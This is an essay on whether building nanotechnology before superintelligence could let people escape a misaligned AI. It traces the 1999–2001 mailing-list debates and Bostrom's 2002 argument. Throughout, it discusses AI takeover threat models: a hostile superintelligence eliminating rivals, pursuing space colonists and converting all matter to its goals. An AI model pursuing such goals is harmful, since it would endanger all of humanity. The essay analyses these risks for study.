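# Whether developing nanotechnology first could be a hedge against a misaligned superintelligence

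## What the hedge is and what it assumes

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building large products by placing molecules under programmed mechanical control. Superintelligence is a proposed kind of AI, far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Since the late 1990s, futurists have argued about which should come first. One argument for developing molecular manufacturing first is that it could let some people leave Earth before anyone built a superintelligence. Machines that could turn cheap chemicals into almost any product, including more of the same machines, would let a small group build spaceships and habitats without a whole industrial economy behind it. If the superintelligence turned out to be hostile or indifferent to humans, the people who had left might survive even if those on Earth died.

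den Otter (1999), a contributor to a futurist mailing list, gave an early version of this in a post of July that year. Nanotechnology advanced enough to destroy the world, den Otter reasoned, could surely also carry people into space and keep them alive there. People could run from nanotechnology, hide from it or even fight it, but they could do none of these things with a superhuman AI. That last claim is awkward for the hedge. The ships den Otter had in mind would take people away from a disaster caused by nanotechnology. For the hedge to work, they would also have to keep people safe from the AI.

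### Molecular manufacturing

The idea comes from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose version of it changed between 1986 and 1992. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", machines smaller than a living cell that would build things, including copies of themselves, a few atoms at a time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his estimate of how fast an assembler could copy itself. He estimated that its parts would contain under 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In a bottle of suitable chemicals, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. An assembler would need materials, energy and instructions from outside.

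Drexler had dropped the free-floating assembler by the time of *Nanosystems* (1992), his detailed engineering study. He explains in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006) that further study had shown it to be needlessly complex and inefficient. He instead proposed what people now call a nanofactory, a machine perhaps the size of a desktop appliance that does molecular manufacturing and can make more nanofactories.

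Freitas and Merkle describe the 1992 design. A solution of small organic molecules enters through a mechanism that sorts and orients them. Mills, which repeat one operation at high speed, join the molecules into blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Programmable arms assemble those blocks into bigger ones, which larger arms then assemble further. After ten stages, the machine delivers a product of about 1 kg and 20 cm in roughly an hour. The factory also weighs about 1 kg, so it can copy itself in about an hour if it can make every part it contains. That condition is important because a factory that had to import even one kind of part would grow only as fast as somebody supplied that part.

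No nanofactory exists. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018), a study of how the technology would affect society, says that it may not be feasible. The charity evaluator GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether it is (*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, 2015). Any figure for what a nanofactory could do therefore rests on theoretical calculation, mostly Drexler's.

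A "nanotechnology-first path" is a course of history (or a policy) in which nanofactories exist before superintelligence does. "Nanotechnology" here has its older, narrower sense, for which many authors now write "atomically precise manufacturing". As Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015), that term means roughly the same as "molecular manufacturing". On its own, "nanotechnology" now often refers to fine particles, coatings and other work that has little to do with either.

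### Why the speed of copying matters

People who leave Earth for good have to take an industrial base with them. Billy Brown (1999), who was arguing against den Otter on the same mailing list, estimated that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists to sustain itself and several million people to advance its technology. No plausible fleet could carry that many. A factory that can build any part and also copy itself would replace most of those specialists and most of their equipment. The hedge therefore depends on self-copying manufacturing, because better rockets alone would not be enough.

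How quickly a group could get ready to leave depends on the doubling time. Among the capabilities that Drexler derives in *Nanosystems*, as GiveWell lists them, are production systems that double their capital stock in under 10^4 seconds, or 2.8 hours. If nothing interferes, the mass of machinery after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

where M₀ is the starting mass and T is the doubling time. Start with 1 kg and take T as the full 10^4 seconds. Thirty doublings multiply the mass by 2^30, which is about 1.07 billion, and they take 3 × 10^5 seconds, or three and a half days. A billion kilograms is roughly 2,400 times the mass of the International Space Station.

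The sum is easy to repeat for other doubling times:

| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 1 kg to a billion kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | Drexler's assembler of 1986 | 8.3 hours |
| 1 hour | The 1992 desktop factory, if it can make all its own parts | 30 hours |
| 10^4 seconds | Upper limit claimed in *Nanosystems* | 3.5 days |
| 10^6 seconds (11.6 days) | A hundred times slower than that limit | 347 days |
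| 1 year | About three thousand times slower | 30 years |

Even if Drexler were wrong by a factor of a hundred, a group with one nanofactory would still have a large industry within a year. If he were wrong by a factor of several thousand, the group would need a generation to build it.

All of these are ideal cases. Feedstock, energy, cooling and design would each slow a real programme down, and Drexler gives each its own section in *Nanosystems*.

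Feedstock is cheap, but a lot of it is needed. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* lists the inputs as ordinary bulk chemicals such as methanol and ammonia, and Freitas and Merkle, who cite *Nanosystems*, put raw materials at about $0.10 to $0.50 per kilogram. A billion kilograms would then cost $100 million to $500 million, which a rich individual could afford. Delivery is harder, because half of the total goes in during the last doubling. For those 2.8 hours, somebody has to supply about 54 tonnes of prepared chemicals every second. Away from Earth there is no chemical industry to buy from, so the travellers would have to mine and refine their own. Drexler expected them to use asteroids, and the Foresight Institute notes that he gave the subject a chapter in *Engines of Creation*.

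Energy and heat set a similar limit. Suppose, for illustration, that making each kilogram releases one kilowatt-hour of heat. The factories would then have to shed about 190 gigawatts during the last doubling, roughly the electrical output of 190 large nuclear reactors. Growth would stop being exponential long before that point and would continue only as fast as the power supply and cooling allowed.

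The ship also has to be designed. A nanofactory makes what its data files describe, and copying the factory doesn't produce plans for a ship. Someone has to design and test a closed life-support system that runs for decades. Rapid prototyping would shorten the engineering, but no one can quickly find out whether a sealed habitat keeps people healthy for ten years. Three and a half days is therefore a lower bound on only one part of the job, and other parts would probably take longer.

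### Misalignment, and what makes something a hedge

A superintelligence is misaligned if its goals conflict with human survival or interests. Texts from around 2000 usually say "unfriendly". Neither word implies that the AI hates people. In 1999, den Otter worried that an AI might find a better use for the atoms in human bodies, and an AI with ordinary goals could reach that conclusion if human welfare was not among them. A misaligned superintelligence would still be extremely good at achieving its goals, including at designing spacecraft, because misalignment is not a malfunction or a lack of intelligence.

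A hedge is something that helps if the main bet goes badly. Fire insurance is worth having because it pays when the house burns down, and it would be worth much less if the insurer kept all its money in the same house. Nanotechnology's value as a hedge against misaligned superintelligence is therefore only what it adds in worlds where a misaligned superintelligence exists. This rules out most of the usual reasons for wanting it. Cheap goods and better medicine may be excellent reasons to build nanofactories, but people would enjoy them mainly in worlds where AI went well or never arrived.

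In symbols, the hedge is worth buying if

p × q × v > c

Here p is the probability that a misaligned superintelligence destroys the people who stay on Earth, q is the probability that a group survives because it left, v is the value of that survival, and c is the cost. The cost applies even if AI turns out fine, and it includes any new danger from nanotechnology.

Umbrello and Baum write the total value of molecular manufacturing as a sum of separate terms for wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI, space travel and everything else. They judge its effect on space travel positive and its effect on AI negative, and they consider the AI effect one of the largest. They also warn that a plain sum leaves out interactions between sectors. The hedge relies on such an interaction, because space travel becomes far more valuable if AI goes wrong. But the negative effect on AI still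 has to be counted. If nanofactories make a bad outcome from AI more likely, the ships partly protect against a danger that nanofactories increased.

### The five assumptions

The argument needs all of the following to hold.

1. Nanofactories come first. If a superintelligence arrives before them, there are no ships to leave in, and any nanofactories built afterwards may belong to the superintelligence.

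2. The gap is long enough. The gap is the time between the first nanofactory and the first superintelligence. Within it, people have to design the ships, gather feedstock and power, build, test and depart. The dates in the July 1999 exchange were 2015 for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI above the human level, which gives five years. Growth at anything like Drexler's rates would fit into that easily. Whether the design work would fit is much less clear.

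3. The gap itself is survivable. den Otter was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an advocate of building superhuman AI as soon as possible, and pointed out that five years was also ample time to wipe out civilisation, if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky seemed to think. One danger is nanowar, meaning war fought with weapons made by molecular manufacturing. GiveWell mentions new types of drones, and centrifuges for enriching uranium, as things that would become much easier to produce, and reports a concern that one country might use force to keep another from getting nanofactories. The other danger is grey goo, self-replicating machines that consume the environment to copy themselves. Drexler told GiveWell that this could not happen by accident and would take deliberate design. That makes it less likely, though not impossible, and nanowar seems the more serious threat of the two.

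4. Those who leave get out of reach and stay there. Most of the difficulty is here. In March 1999, in an exchange with den Otter, Brown separated "dumb" disasters, such as grey goo, from a smart one that would build its own spacecraft and come looking for the survivors. den Otter agreed that the Mars colony then under discussion was insurance against the dumb kind. Distance alone is a fair defence against something that does not pursue. Against a superintelligence, the travellers need a sufficient head start (the time between their departure and the launch of whatever pursues them), or a good hiding place, or a superintelligence that does not care to follow.

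5. What survives is worth the cost. The group might be a few dozen people, or a few thousand, and its members might be whoever happened to own an early nanofactory. Somebody who cares mostly about humanity continuing at all will put a high value on even a small surviving colony. Somebody who cares mostly about the billions of people alive now will not, because almost all of them stay behind.

All but the last of these are predictions, and the hedge fails if any one of them is false, so their probabilities multiply. If each of four predictions had an even chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, all four would be true one time in sixteen. These odds are only an illustration, but they show why someone can find every step fairly plausible and still think the hedge is unlikely to work. Even a one-in-sixteen chance of saving some of humanity could be worth a great deal if little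 had to be given up for it.

### Two proposals that resemble it

One version of the hedge is to use nanotechnology to stop AI. The first owners of nanofactories might have enough military and economic power to keep everyone else from building a superintelligence. Writers on AI later called this kind of step a pivotal act, a single action that would prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence for a long time. The plan often appears alongside the idea of escaping to space. In a July 1999 post, for example, den Otter wrote about both moving to space and holding back AI for twenty years. Stopping AI would make escape unnecessary, but it would require power over every laboratory on Earth, whereas people who flee need no power over those who remain.

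The other proposal reverses the order and uses AI to defend against nanotechnology. On this view, grey goo and nanowar are the nearer threats, and quickly building a friendly superintelligence is the best protection from them. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the early transhumanist case for this and objects that expected-value arguments based on speculative probabilities can justify almost any demand for money. The objection also applies to the escape hedge if its supporters argue from a tiny probability and an enormous payoff.

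Both sides could start from the same forecast. In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving and expected nanowar to come before AI. He concluded that somebody had to build a transhuman intelligence very soon, while den Otter concluded from the same numbers that people needed a space vehicle.

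## The first debate over fleeing to space, 1999–2001

den Otter and Yudkowsky were writing to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome ageing, death and other human limits through technology. Both expected minds far smarter than humans to exist within decades, and they called such a mind a "Power". A Power might begin as an AI. It might also begin as a human being after uploading, a hypothetical process that copies a person's mind into a computer, where it could run faster and improve itself. Yudkowsky wanted to build the AI. den Otter wanted to upload himself, and he wanted a spaceship so that he would still be alive when uploading became possible.

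### Waiting on Mars, March 1999

In March 1999, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a "seed AI", one that could improve itself into a superintelligence. He forecast that nanowar would come before 2015, and that a human could not become the first Power until about 2040, or 2025 at the earliest. Den Otter quoted these dates back to him on the 25th. Den Otter wanted a vehicle that could keep people alive for at least ten years. He had in mind Mars, and a larger version of Mars Direct, the engineer Robert Zubrin's plan for sending people there. Research on uploading would continue during the journey and after they arrived.

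On those dates, colonists who left just before a war in 2015 would have had to last until 2040, but their ten years of supplies would have run out in 2025. The next day den Otter discussed a colony that could sustain itself for a couple of decades. People would leave when nanotechnology was becoming practical, after unmanned missions had delivered much of their equipment. If Earth survived, the colony could stay in touch and copy Earth's latest technology.

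Yudkowsky had already replied, within hours of the first message, that the chance of such a colony was effectively zero. He thought the most anyone might hope for was an O'Neill colony, a large habitat in open space, which would need nanotechnology to support itself. He also denied that some humans could survive the Singularity (the arrival of superhuman minds) while others died in it. He argued that anyone who became a Power and was still the same person would not kill everyone else. "We're all in this together," he wrote, and he asked why he should help build a colony if only den Otter would benefit.

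This claim is wrong about disasters in general, since a war could kill everyone on Earth and spare a self-sufficient settlement on Mars. It is more plausible once a Power exists, because everyone within its reach then depends on how it chooses to treat them.

Billy Brown pressed the engineering objection harder. He estimated that even if launch costs fell sharply, a worldwide effort would fall short of a viable colony by a factor of at least 100 in people and 10,000 in mass. In his reply of 31 March, den Otter described a much smaller settlement, with a couple of hundred scientists, several tons of specialised equipment and life support for several decades. He argued that supporting a few hundred people takes far fewer people than supporting millions does, and pointed to the Russian space station Mir, whose crews had handled many breakdowns by improvising. Mir is a poor example, though, because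 its crews relied on regular deliveries from Earth and the colony would have none.

den Otter also listed what the colonists would do once they were alone. They would try to move their minds into something sturdier than a brain, to make their life support last indefinitely, and to lengthen their lives or raise their intelligence. Only if all of this proved too difficult would they build a seed AI and hope for the best. If even that failed, the last survivors would load their frozen colleagues into the main ship and aim it at a part of space likely to contain intelligent life.

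In den Otter's plan, the colonists would leave Earth and upload before anyone built a superintelligence. Brown pointed out that the colony would need computers clever enough to replace its missing workforce, and that these would be close to human-level AI. If such AI was cheap and easy to build, Brown argued, superintelligence would become a problem before grey goo was possible. den Otter agreed that this was a "fairly likely scenario" but said it was no excuse for giving up.

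### Room for error, July 1999

The argument resumed in July, when den Otter called the AI plan suicidally reckless. Yudkowsky had already given dates of 2015 for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI above the human level, and in his reply on the 23rd he added 2040 for uploading, or 2060 for the average person. Den Otter wanted all the members of his project to upload at the same moment so that none could get ahead of the others. Yudkowsky said this would require den Otter to prevent nanowar for 45 years, keep Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40, and stop dictators from uploading themselves for 20.

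den Otter corrected the sum the next day. He needed only the first wave of uploads, in 2040, which cut the waits to 25 years for nanowar and 20 for AI. Since people could escape nanotechnology but not a superhuman AI, he argued in the same message, nanotechnology leaves some room for error while AI leaves little or none.

On 1 August den Otter explained his reasoning. He argued that grey goo might kill a great many people but probably not everyone, while a malevolent AI would leave no survivors. He also doubted that goo would take people by surprise, because a machine that can live and copy itself in the open is advanced nanotechnology. He thought cheap spacecraft and habitats would allow people to start moving off Earth well before anyone could build such a machine.

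Yudkowsky had agreed on 25 July that superhuman intelligence was the ultimate weapon, and an inescapable one. Den Otter then compared him to someone punching holes in a sinking ship instead of building a life raft. Yudkowsky replied on 28 July, "There is no life raft." But he rejected the idea that nanotechnology would leave more room for error. On 1 August he wrote that he saw little difference between vaporising the Earth and toasting it to charcoal, except that an AI could have a conscience.

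They also disagreed about the odds. In a message of 25 July, which another subscriber, Paul Hughes, quoted the next day, Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at one in a billion (six places among six billion people), or 1% at an extremely optimistic estimate. He put the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10%, at an extremely pessimistic estimate, and concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI. den Otter asked why there should be only six places when there could be 600 or 6,000. In response to the 10% figure, he asked who would get into a machine that killed its user 90% of the time. He thought mass uploading would give everyone a better than 10% chance of survival, and those directly involved up to 50%.

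Neither of them derived these percentages from anything, but Yudkowsky also made an argument that doesn't depend on them. Slowing AI down might improve the odds of uploading relative to AI, but it would also leave more time for a war that would end both projects. Any improvement in those odds therefore has to be weighed against the added risk that everyone dies during the delay, and he thought that risk would rise by much more.

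### The timetable after the first assembler

On 5 August den Otter pointed out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's forecasts. Yudkowsky expected almost everything Drexler had written about to arrive within a year of the first assembler, but uploading to arrive 25 years after it. Den Otter said that if nanotechnology was that powerful, uploading could be feasible by 2020, about the same time as AI.

In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) conceded much of this the same day. He had taken the 2040 date from an article by Ralph Merkle, who later co-wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He now admitted that the article did not give that date and only described mapping a brain's wiring, which he did not think would preserve a working mind. Merkle had also not allowed for nanotechnology. If somebody built an assembler, Yudkowsky would count the time from then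 instead. The table gives his estimates, with calendar dates that assume the first assembler is built at the start of 2015. The 2020 date for AI comes from his July message.

| Development | Time after the first assembler | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Military goo (self-copying weapons) | 3 months | April 2015 |
| Spaceships | 6 months | July 2015 |
| Shields against grey goo | 1 year | January 2016 |
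| Working lunar colony | 2 years | January 2017 |
| Uploading | 4 years | January 2019 |
| AI above the human level | 5 years | 2020 |
| Uploading as an ordinary consumer service | 6 years | January 2021 |

These were guesses, and 2015 passed without an assembler. They are still useful for checking whether the escape plan could have worked on its critic's assumptions.

Weapons would arrive three months before ships, nine months before shields against ordinary grey goo, and 21 months before the lunar colony. Yudkowsky said there would never be shields against military goo. den Otter had suggested waiting out the danger in a simple bunker somewhere remote, such as Australia, until he could grow a spacecraft. That wait would be only three months, but the ship would then leave in the middle of a war, with nowhere to go for another 18 months unless it could keep its passengers alive on its own.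 den Otter also wanted a project to design escape craft and habitats and test them in virtual reality before any assembler existed, which would at least have moved some of the slowest work out of those first months.

Uploading would take four of the five years before AI, leaving den Otter's group one year to become Powers. Most of the public would still be waiting when the AI arrived.

Even that one year is probably too generous. The July date for AI did not factor in nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky expected computers made with nanotechnology to make AI much easier to build. In March 2000 he told someone who hoped to prevent nanowar that the task was hopeless in the long run (Yudkowsky, 2000). He advised them to hold off the war for at least a couple of years after the first nanocomputers and get those machines to four AI researchers, including him. He said he needed at least 10^17 operations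 per second. With 10^21, which he equated to a hundred times human capacity at a hundred times human speed, he thought he could probably build AI by brute force.

If two years were enough and the nanocomputers arrived with the first assembler, AI would come in about 2017, two years before uploading. By Yudkowsky's numbers, nanotechnology would then have hastened the AI that den Otter was trying to get ahead of.

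### Who would own the assembler

The timetable covers what would be technically possible, but Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to let people like den Otter do it. If Zyvex, a company then trying to build an assembler, succeeded, he thought the US government would confiscate everything unless the company kept its work secret until it could fight the government and win. Secrecy would require Zyvex to develop every application alone, and it did not seem to have considered military ones. So the government would get the technology. It would then conquer the world or keep the technology secret, or the secret would leak and somebody would try a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Yudkowsky expected either a dictatorship or a nanowar, and could not see how the lunar colonies would come about.

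In that same message, he had predicted a working lunar colony two years after the assembler. The two claims are consistent because one is about engineering and the other is about who controls the technology. Control matters more for the hedge, because a government with the first nanofactories might well build spaceships but would decide who went on them.

Yudkowsky based his case for expecting war on a comparison with nuclear weapons. When den Otter pointed out that more than fifty years had passed without a nuclear war, Yudkowsky replied that this was because of particular conditions. Only two countries had enough warheads to damage the planet. A full arsenal took years to build, so others could see it coming, and because the two sides had built up gradually, either could answer an attack with roughly equal force. Warheads also couldn't copy themselves. With mature nanotechnology, he argued,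 one person in a laboratory could go from nothing to a complete arsenal in hours. No balance of power would restrain a first strike, and there would be too many players.

If he was right, sharing the technology widely would make matters worse. Hughes had proposed an open-source movement for nanotechnology to keep secretive governments and corporations from monopolizing it. That might prevent the dictatorship, but more people would have arsenals.

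During 1999, Yudkowsky's fear shifted from accidents to deliberate war. In January he predicted that researchers would naively publish their work and someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. By November he no longer worried about goo, because he thought any half-sane designer could avoid the problem. He had been reading about the two world wars and had become convinced that countries in a real war use every weapon they have.

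This weakens den Otter's case for escape. He had argued that people can avoid, trick or destroy goo because it is stupid, but the soldiers directing military goo can notice a departing ship and aim at it. Nanowar falls somewhere between Brown's dumb and smart disasters, and a colony that was safe from grey goo might still be a target in a war.

### Space as protection from everything except AI, March 2000

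The exchange stopped for some months and resumed because Bill Joy, of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had begun warning the press about self-replicating machines. On 12 March 2000 den Otter welcomed the coverage. He wrote that advanced technology would probably kill everyone sooner or later, and that getting into space looked like the only way out. He added that going to space wouldn't help much against AI, "just nano", but that it never hurt to try.

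The concession changed his position less than it seems, because he had never planned to be within an AI's reach while still an ordinary human. But it means that the early advocate of escape did not think escape would work against a superintelligence.

A few hours later, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the debate in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* by offering den Otter a "Sysop Mind", an AI that would let him upload and improve himself but would not let him harm others. The AI would always have to be more intelligent than him. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI with such instructions was realistic before 2015, but that uploading a thousand people simultaneously by then was not.

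den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. It could decide at any time that it had better things to do, or a glitch could change its goals, and nobody else would be strong enough to stop it. He would switch on an AI only in desperate circumstances, for instance if grey goo was eating the planet, or if the life support on a space station was failing beyond repair. Yudkowsky could go ahead with his research, but should wait with the final steps until it was clear that uploading and escape to space were not going to succeed.

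In the same message, den Otter suggested putting uploaded people into separate self-sufficient capsules and launching them into space, so that any fight between the new Powers would be between separate craft. He had thought of distance as protection from other superhuman minds, but only from equals who started at the same time.

Dan Fabulich, another subscriber, asked why they could not work on both space travel and AI, since each needed different specialists and someone in orbit could even work on the AI by radio. He thought space would be comparatively safe from nanowar and the other dangers of Earth's surface, but would not help much against a hostile AI. He argued that a Mind bent on destroying all potential rivals, especially one with nanotechnology, would hunt people down wherever they were, and that uploading would not save them because the AI would be far ahead of them.

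Damien Broderick, a science fiction writer on the list, objected that people in space would lose bone mass and suffer constant radiation. In *Space colonies*, den Otter (2000) replied that existing technology could fix both problems quite easily and that nanotechnology would allow very large habitats. Fabulich was more cautious and said only that he assumed the problems would be solved, which he called no small task.

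Yudkowsky was "totally on board with both", but he worried that den Otter wanted to outlaw AI, which might delay it until a nanotechnology catastrophe killed most of Earth's population, or all life in the Solar System. In reply, den Otter said that he had written "curbed", not outlawed, and that getting into space as soon as possible was in everyone's interest. Two days later he explained that curbing meant private individuals would try to persuade the leading AI scientists and their funders to stop. If that failed, they would turn to "coercive" means, which he left to the reader's imagination. Fabulich doubted that a ban was practical. Yudkowsky's route to AI began with a better programming language and a very good debugger, and Fabulich asked whether anyone was going to outlaw debuggers. He granted that enough roadblocks might, in principle, let den Otter upload first.

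Within a day of restarting the debate, the three agreed about the ships, and none was relying on distance to protect people from a hostile superintelligence. But they disagreed about AI. Fabulich's reason for not relying on distance assumed that the AI would want to eliminate every potential rival. den Otter thought any rational Mind would want that, because controlling its surroundings would improve its chances of survival. Yudkowsky had denied that survival requires a monopoly on resources. If he was right, an AI could endanger people in its way on Earth and still have no reason to chase a colony.

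### Whether nanotechnology needs AI, July 2000

Until then, everyone in the debate had assumed that nanotechnology could come before AI. In July, Fabulich (2000) argued in *No nanotech before AI* that it could not. Builders already have cranes and other machines that can move every part of a building into place, but robots still can't build a skyscraper on their own from raw materials and blueprints. The hard part is automating the work, and assemblers would not make that any easier. He expected engineers with the first universal assembler to be where they already were with robots, making unstoppable but gradual progress.

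A superhuman AI could solve the problem, but then nanotechnology would depend on AI to be useful, and uploading almost certainly requires nanotechnology. So den Otter's group could not win a race against AI if it needed AI to finish. Fabulich advised anyone who gave such an AI nanotechnology to step back, or better, to fly away in a rocket and hope that the AI would be friendly.

John Clark objected that an embryo builds itself with no intelligence. He thought Fabulich had been misled by the size of the parts, and that molecules are easier to work with than girders. The embryo does show that fixed instructions can direct a very complicated construction, but evolution took a very long time to produce those instructions, and engineers would have to write their own.

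The comparison with a building site is also a weaker objection to the desktop nanofactory than to the free-floating assembler. In the nanofactory, Drexler's later design, mills repeat one operation in a fixed place, and industry has long automated such work. Fabulich's conclusion is also too strong because even if nanotechnology needs some AI, it may not need a superintelligence. den Otter had planned all along to use "mildly intelligent" computers on Mars and a "dumb" AI to run the uploading. Fabulich's argument defeats that plan only if no such limited system could do the job.

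The economist Robin Hanson agreed with Fabulich that progress would be gradual. He saw nanotechnology as a kind of manufacturing equipment. Manufacturing made up about 17% of the US economy and physical capital earned perhaps 20% of income, so the equipment accounted for about 3.5% of the economy.

Yudkowsky also suggested that early nanotechnology might not be fully automatic. Teams of engineers might have to assemble anything more complicated than raw diamond and watch for errors. Materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars per gram at first, with the price falling tenfold every year or so. Robert Bradbury agreed about the engineers and doubted that enough young people were preparing for the work.

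If the material started at a million dollars per gram and its price fell tenfold each year, it would take six years to reach $1 per gram. The material for a hundred-tonne ship would then cost $100 million. Starting from a thousand dollars per gram, it would take three years. Both timetables are much slower than Yudkowsky's from August 1999, when he expected spaceships in six months.

The military effects would come sooner. Automated production of plain diamond would give its owner superior fighter jets, he wrote, and the ability to separate isotopes and mass-produce nuclear weapons would follow not long after. Nanocomputers would also come early, since they were the only product that could justify the initial price. A gradual arrival would probably be good for the world, as Yudkowsky said, because people would have time to adjust, but it would be bad for anyone planning to flee to space,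 because spaceships would come last.

### Whose survival

Some of the disagreement was moral, so better forecasts would not have settled it. den Otter judged outcomes by whether he would survive them. He held that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, and that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. He wrote that it would make no difference to the dead if the Earth, the galaxy or the universe were wiped out.

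Yudkowsky objected that if only one person could become a Power, everyone with this goal would have reason to sabotage everyone else, a situation he called a snake-pit. In response, den Otter proposed letting anyone join and uploading all the members together. He still had to persuade strangers to help with a project in which the quickest member might turn on the rest if things went wrong.

Yudkowsky had openly declared that his first allegiance was not to humanity, and on 1 August 1999 he wrote that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. He wanted to bring about whatever was objectively right, and expected a superintelligence to be better at finding that out than he was. He also claimed that AI was humanity's best chance. He usually put the odds that it would be benevolent at about 50%, but he held this view even on days when he put them at 10%.

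He also estimated the value of delay. Assuming an average population of 100 million over 50,000 years, he calculated that humanity had accumulated five trillion years of experience. Another decade for six billion people would add about 1%, which he considered insignificant. den Otter answered that a decade mattered a great deal to the person who got it, and that past generations were irrelevant.

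Much of the hedge's value depends on this question. Suppose delaying AI gives a thousand people an even chance of escaping a disaster that would otherwise kill them, which saves 500 lives on average. If the delay also adds more than about a one-in-twelve-million chance that all six billion people die, it causes more deaths than it prevents on average. A member of the thousand who counts only his own life would still favor the delay.

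An impartial observer could value survivors for more than their number, because they could begin again. Yudkowsky did so when he described the death of most people on Earth as a partial loss and the death of all life in the Solar System as a total one. On this view, even someone who would be left behind could want the ship to leave.

### AI has to come first, January 2001

By January 2001 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and described his work as the only path to survival for humanity. He was replying to John Marlow, who considered nanotechnology by far the biggest risk but wanted it for its nearly limitless benefits, and thought superhuman AI offered only certain disaster. Yudkowsky took the opposite view. Success with Friendly AI, meaning AI that stays benevolent towards humans, would make nanotechnology easier to survive, and success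 with nanotechnology would do nothing for AI. It would in fact hand anyone with a nanocomputer the means to build an AI by brute force, without any wisdom or understanding. He saw no way of developing nanotechnology that did not end in a short war. He then wrote the chance of human survival as a product:

P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it Friendly)

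The formula has no term for surviving nanotechnology, so under it everyone dies unless AI comes first. His position had been less absolute the year before, when he hoped that a couple of years without nanowar would be enough to build an AI on nanocomputers.

To see what is at stake, put the missing term back. Let a be the chance that AI comes first, f the chance that people survive if it does, and n the chance that they survive if nanotechnology comes first. Then

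P(survival) = a × f + (1 − a) × n

Hurrying AI raises a, which improves the odds only if f is greater than n. Yudkowsky set n at zero, so any chance of a Friendly AI was a reason to hurry. den Otter thought f was low and n was respectable. If f is 10%, Yudkowsky's pessimistic figure, den Otter's estimate that n was above 10% for everyone favours nanotechnology first. If f is 50%, AI first is at least as good even for the people den Otter expected to do best.

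A spaceship can raise n, but only by getting people through the dangers of nanotechnology. They would still have to deal with AI afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) took up this point in an argument about which technology should come first. To deal with the problem, den Otter proposed uploading before AI arrived. Without uploading, the survivors of a nanowar would later face a superintelligence, and he had already conceded that distance would not protect them from it.

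In 2000, Yudkowsky told the list that if an AI did not decide to kill people within a couple of hours, they would not have to fear it for eternity. In 2001 he thought AI was much less risky than nanotechnology and believed he knew how to make it Friendly. He later became one of the best-known people warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. That change of mind lowers f in the formula and removes his reason for hurrying AI, but it does not raise n. Anyone who wants nanotechnology first still has to explain how people would survive both the nanotechnology and the AI that came after it.

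## Why building nanotechnology first leaves AI still to be built, 2002–2008

People who survived a nanotechnology disaster would still live in a world where somebody could build a superintelligence. Bostrom (2002) made this point in *Existential Risks* as part of a general argument about which of the two technologies should come first. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

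Bostrom listed the ways Earth-originating intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly from most to least probable. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that everyone lives in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, but it means he thought nanotechnology was more likely than superintelligence to cause extinction. He therefore had more reason to want AI early than someone with the opposite ranking would have.

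### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom granted that superintelligence has dangers of its own, but he thought people would have to face them eventually, whatever they did. He argued that it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. Delaying AI would therefore only postpone its dangers.

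He also thought an early superintelligence would reduce other dangers, including those of nanotechnology. He expected a destructive self-copying machine to be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so the weapon would probably exist for some time before the defence did. Regulators would struggle during that time, because nanotechnology does not need the rare isotopes or large plants that reveal a nuclear weapons programme. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up research so that defences followed the weapons sooner.

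Suppose that, until defences exist, there is a 10% chance each year that someone causes a catastrophe. If the defences take five years to develop, the total chance is 41%. If a superintelligence made the research ten times faster, the dangerous period would last six months and the chance would be about 5%. These numbers are invented to illustrate Bostrom's reasoning about why speed could matter.

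Early nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom's example of bad programming was an AI that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. A nanofactory would not have helped the programmers choose a better goal. A colony on Mars would not have protected its inhabitants either, since the AI would use the matter on Mars too.

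If nanotechnology comes first, people face its dangers without AI's help, and afterwards they face the dangers of superintelligence, which are as large as before. If AI comes first and goes well, it can help people with everything that follows. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* makes the same point with an analogy. In it, children are lost in a wood full of wolves and bears. Whether they would be better off with guns is a tough call, though they might be, but AI could give them an adult.

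The argument for building AI first depends on the AI being aligned, because a misaligned superintelligence would not protect anyone from nanotechnology. Even with an aligned superintelligence, the danger from nanotechnology might remain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that very rapid AI progress could bring. On that view, people who build AI first could face nanotechnology very soon afterwards, and their safety would depend on how much the AI helped them.

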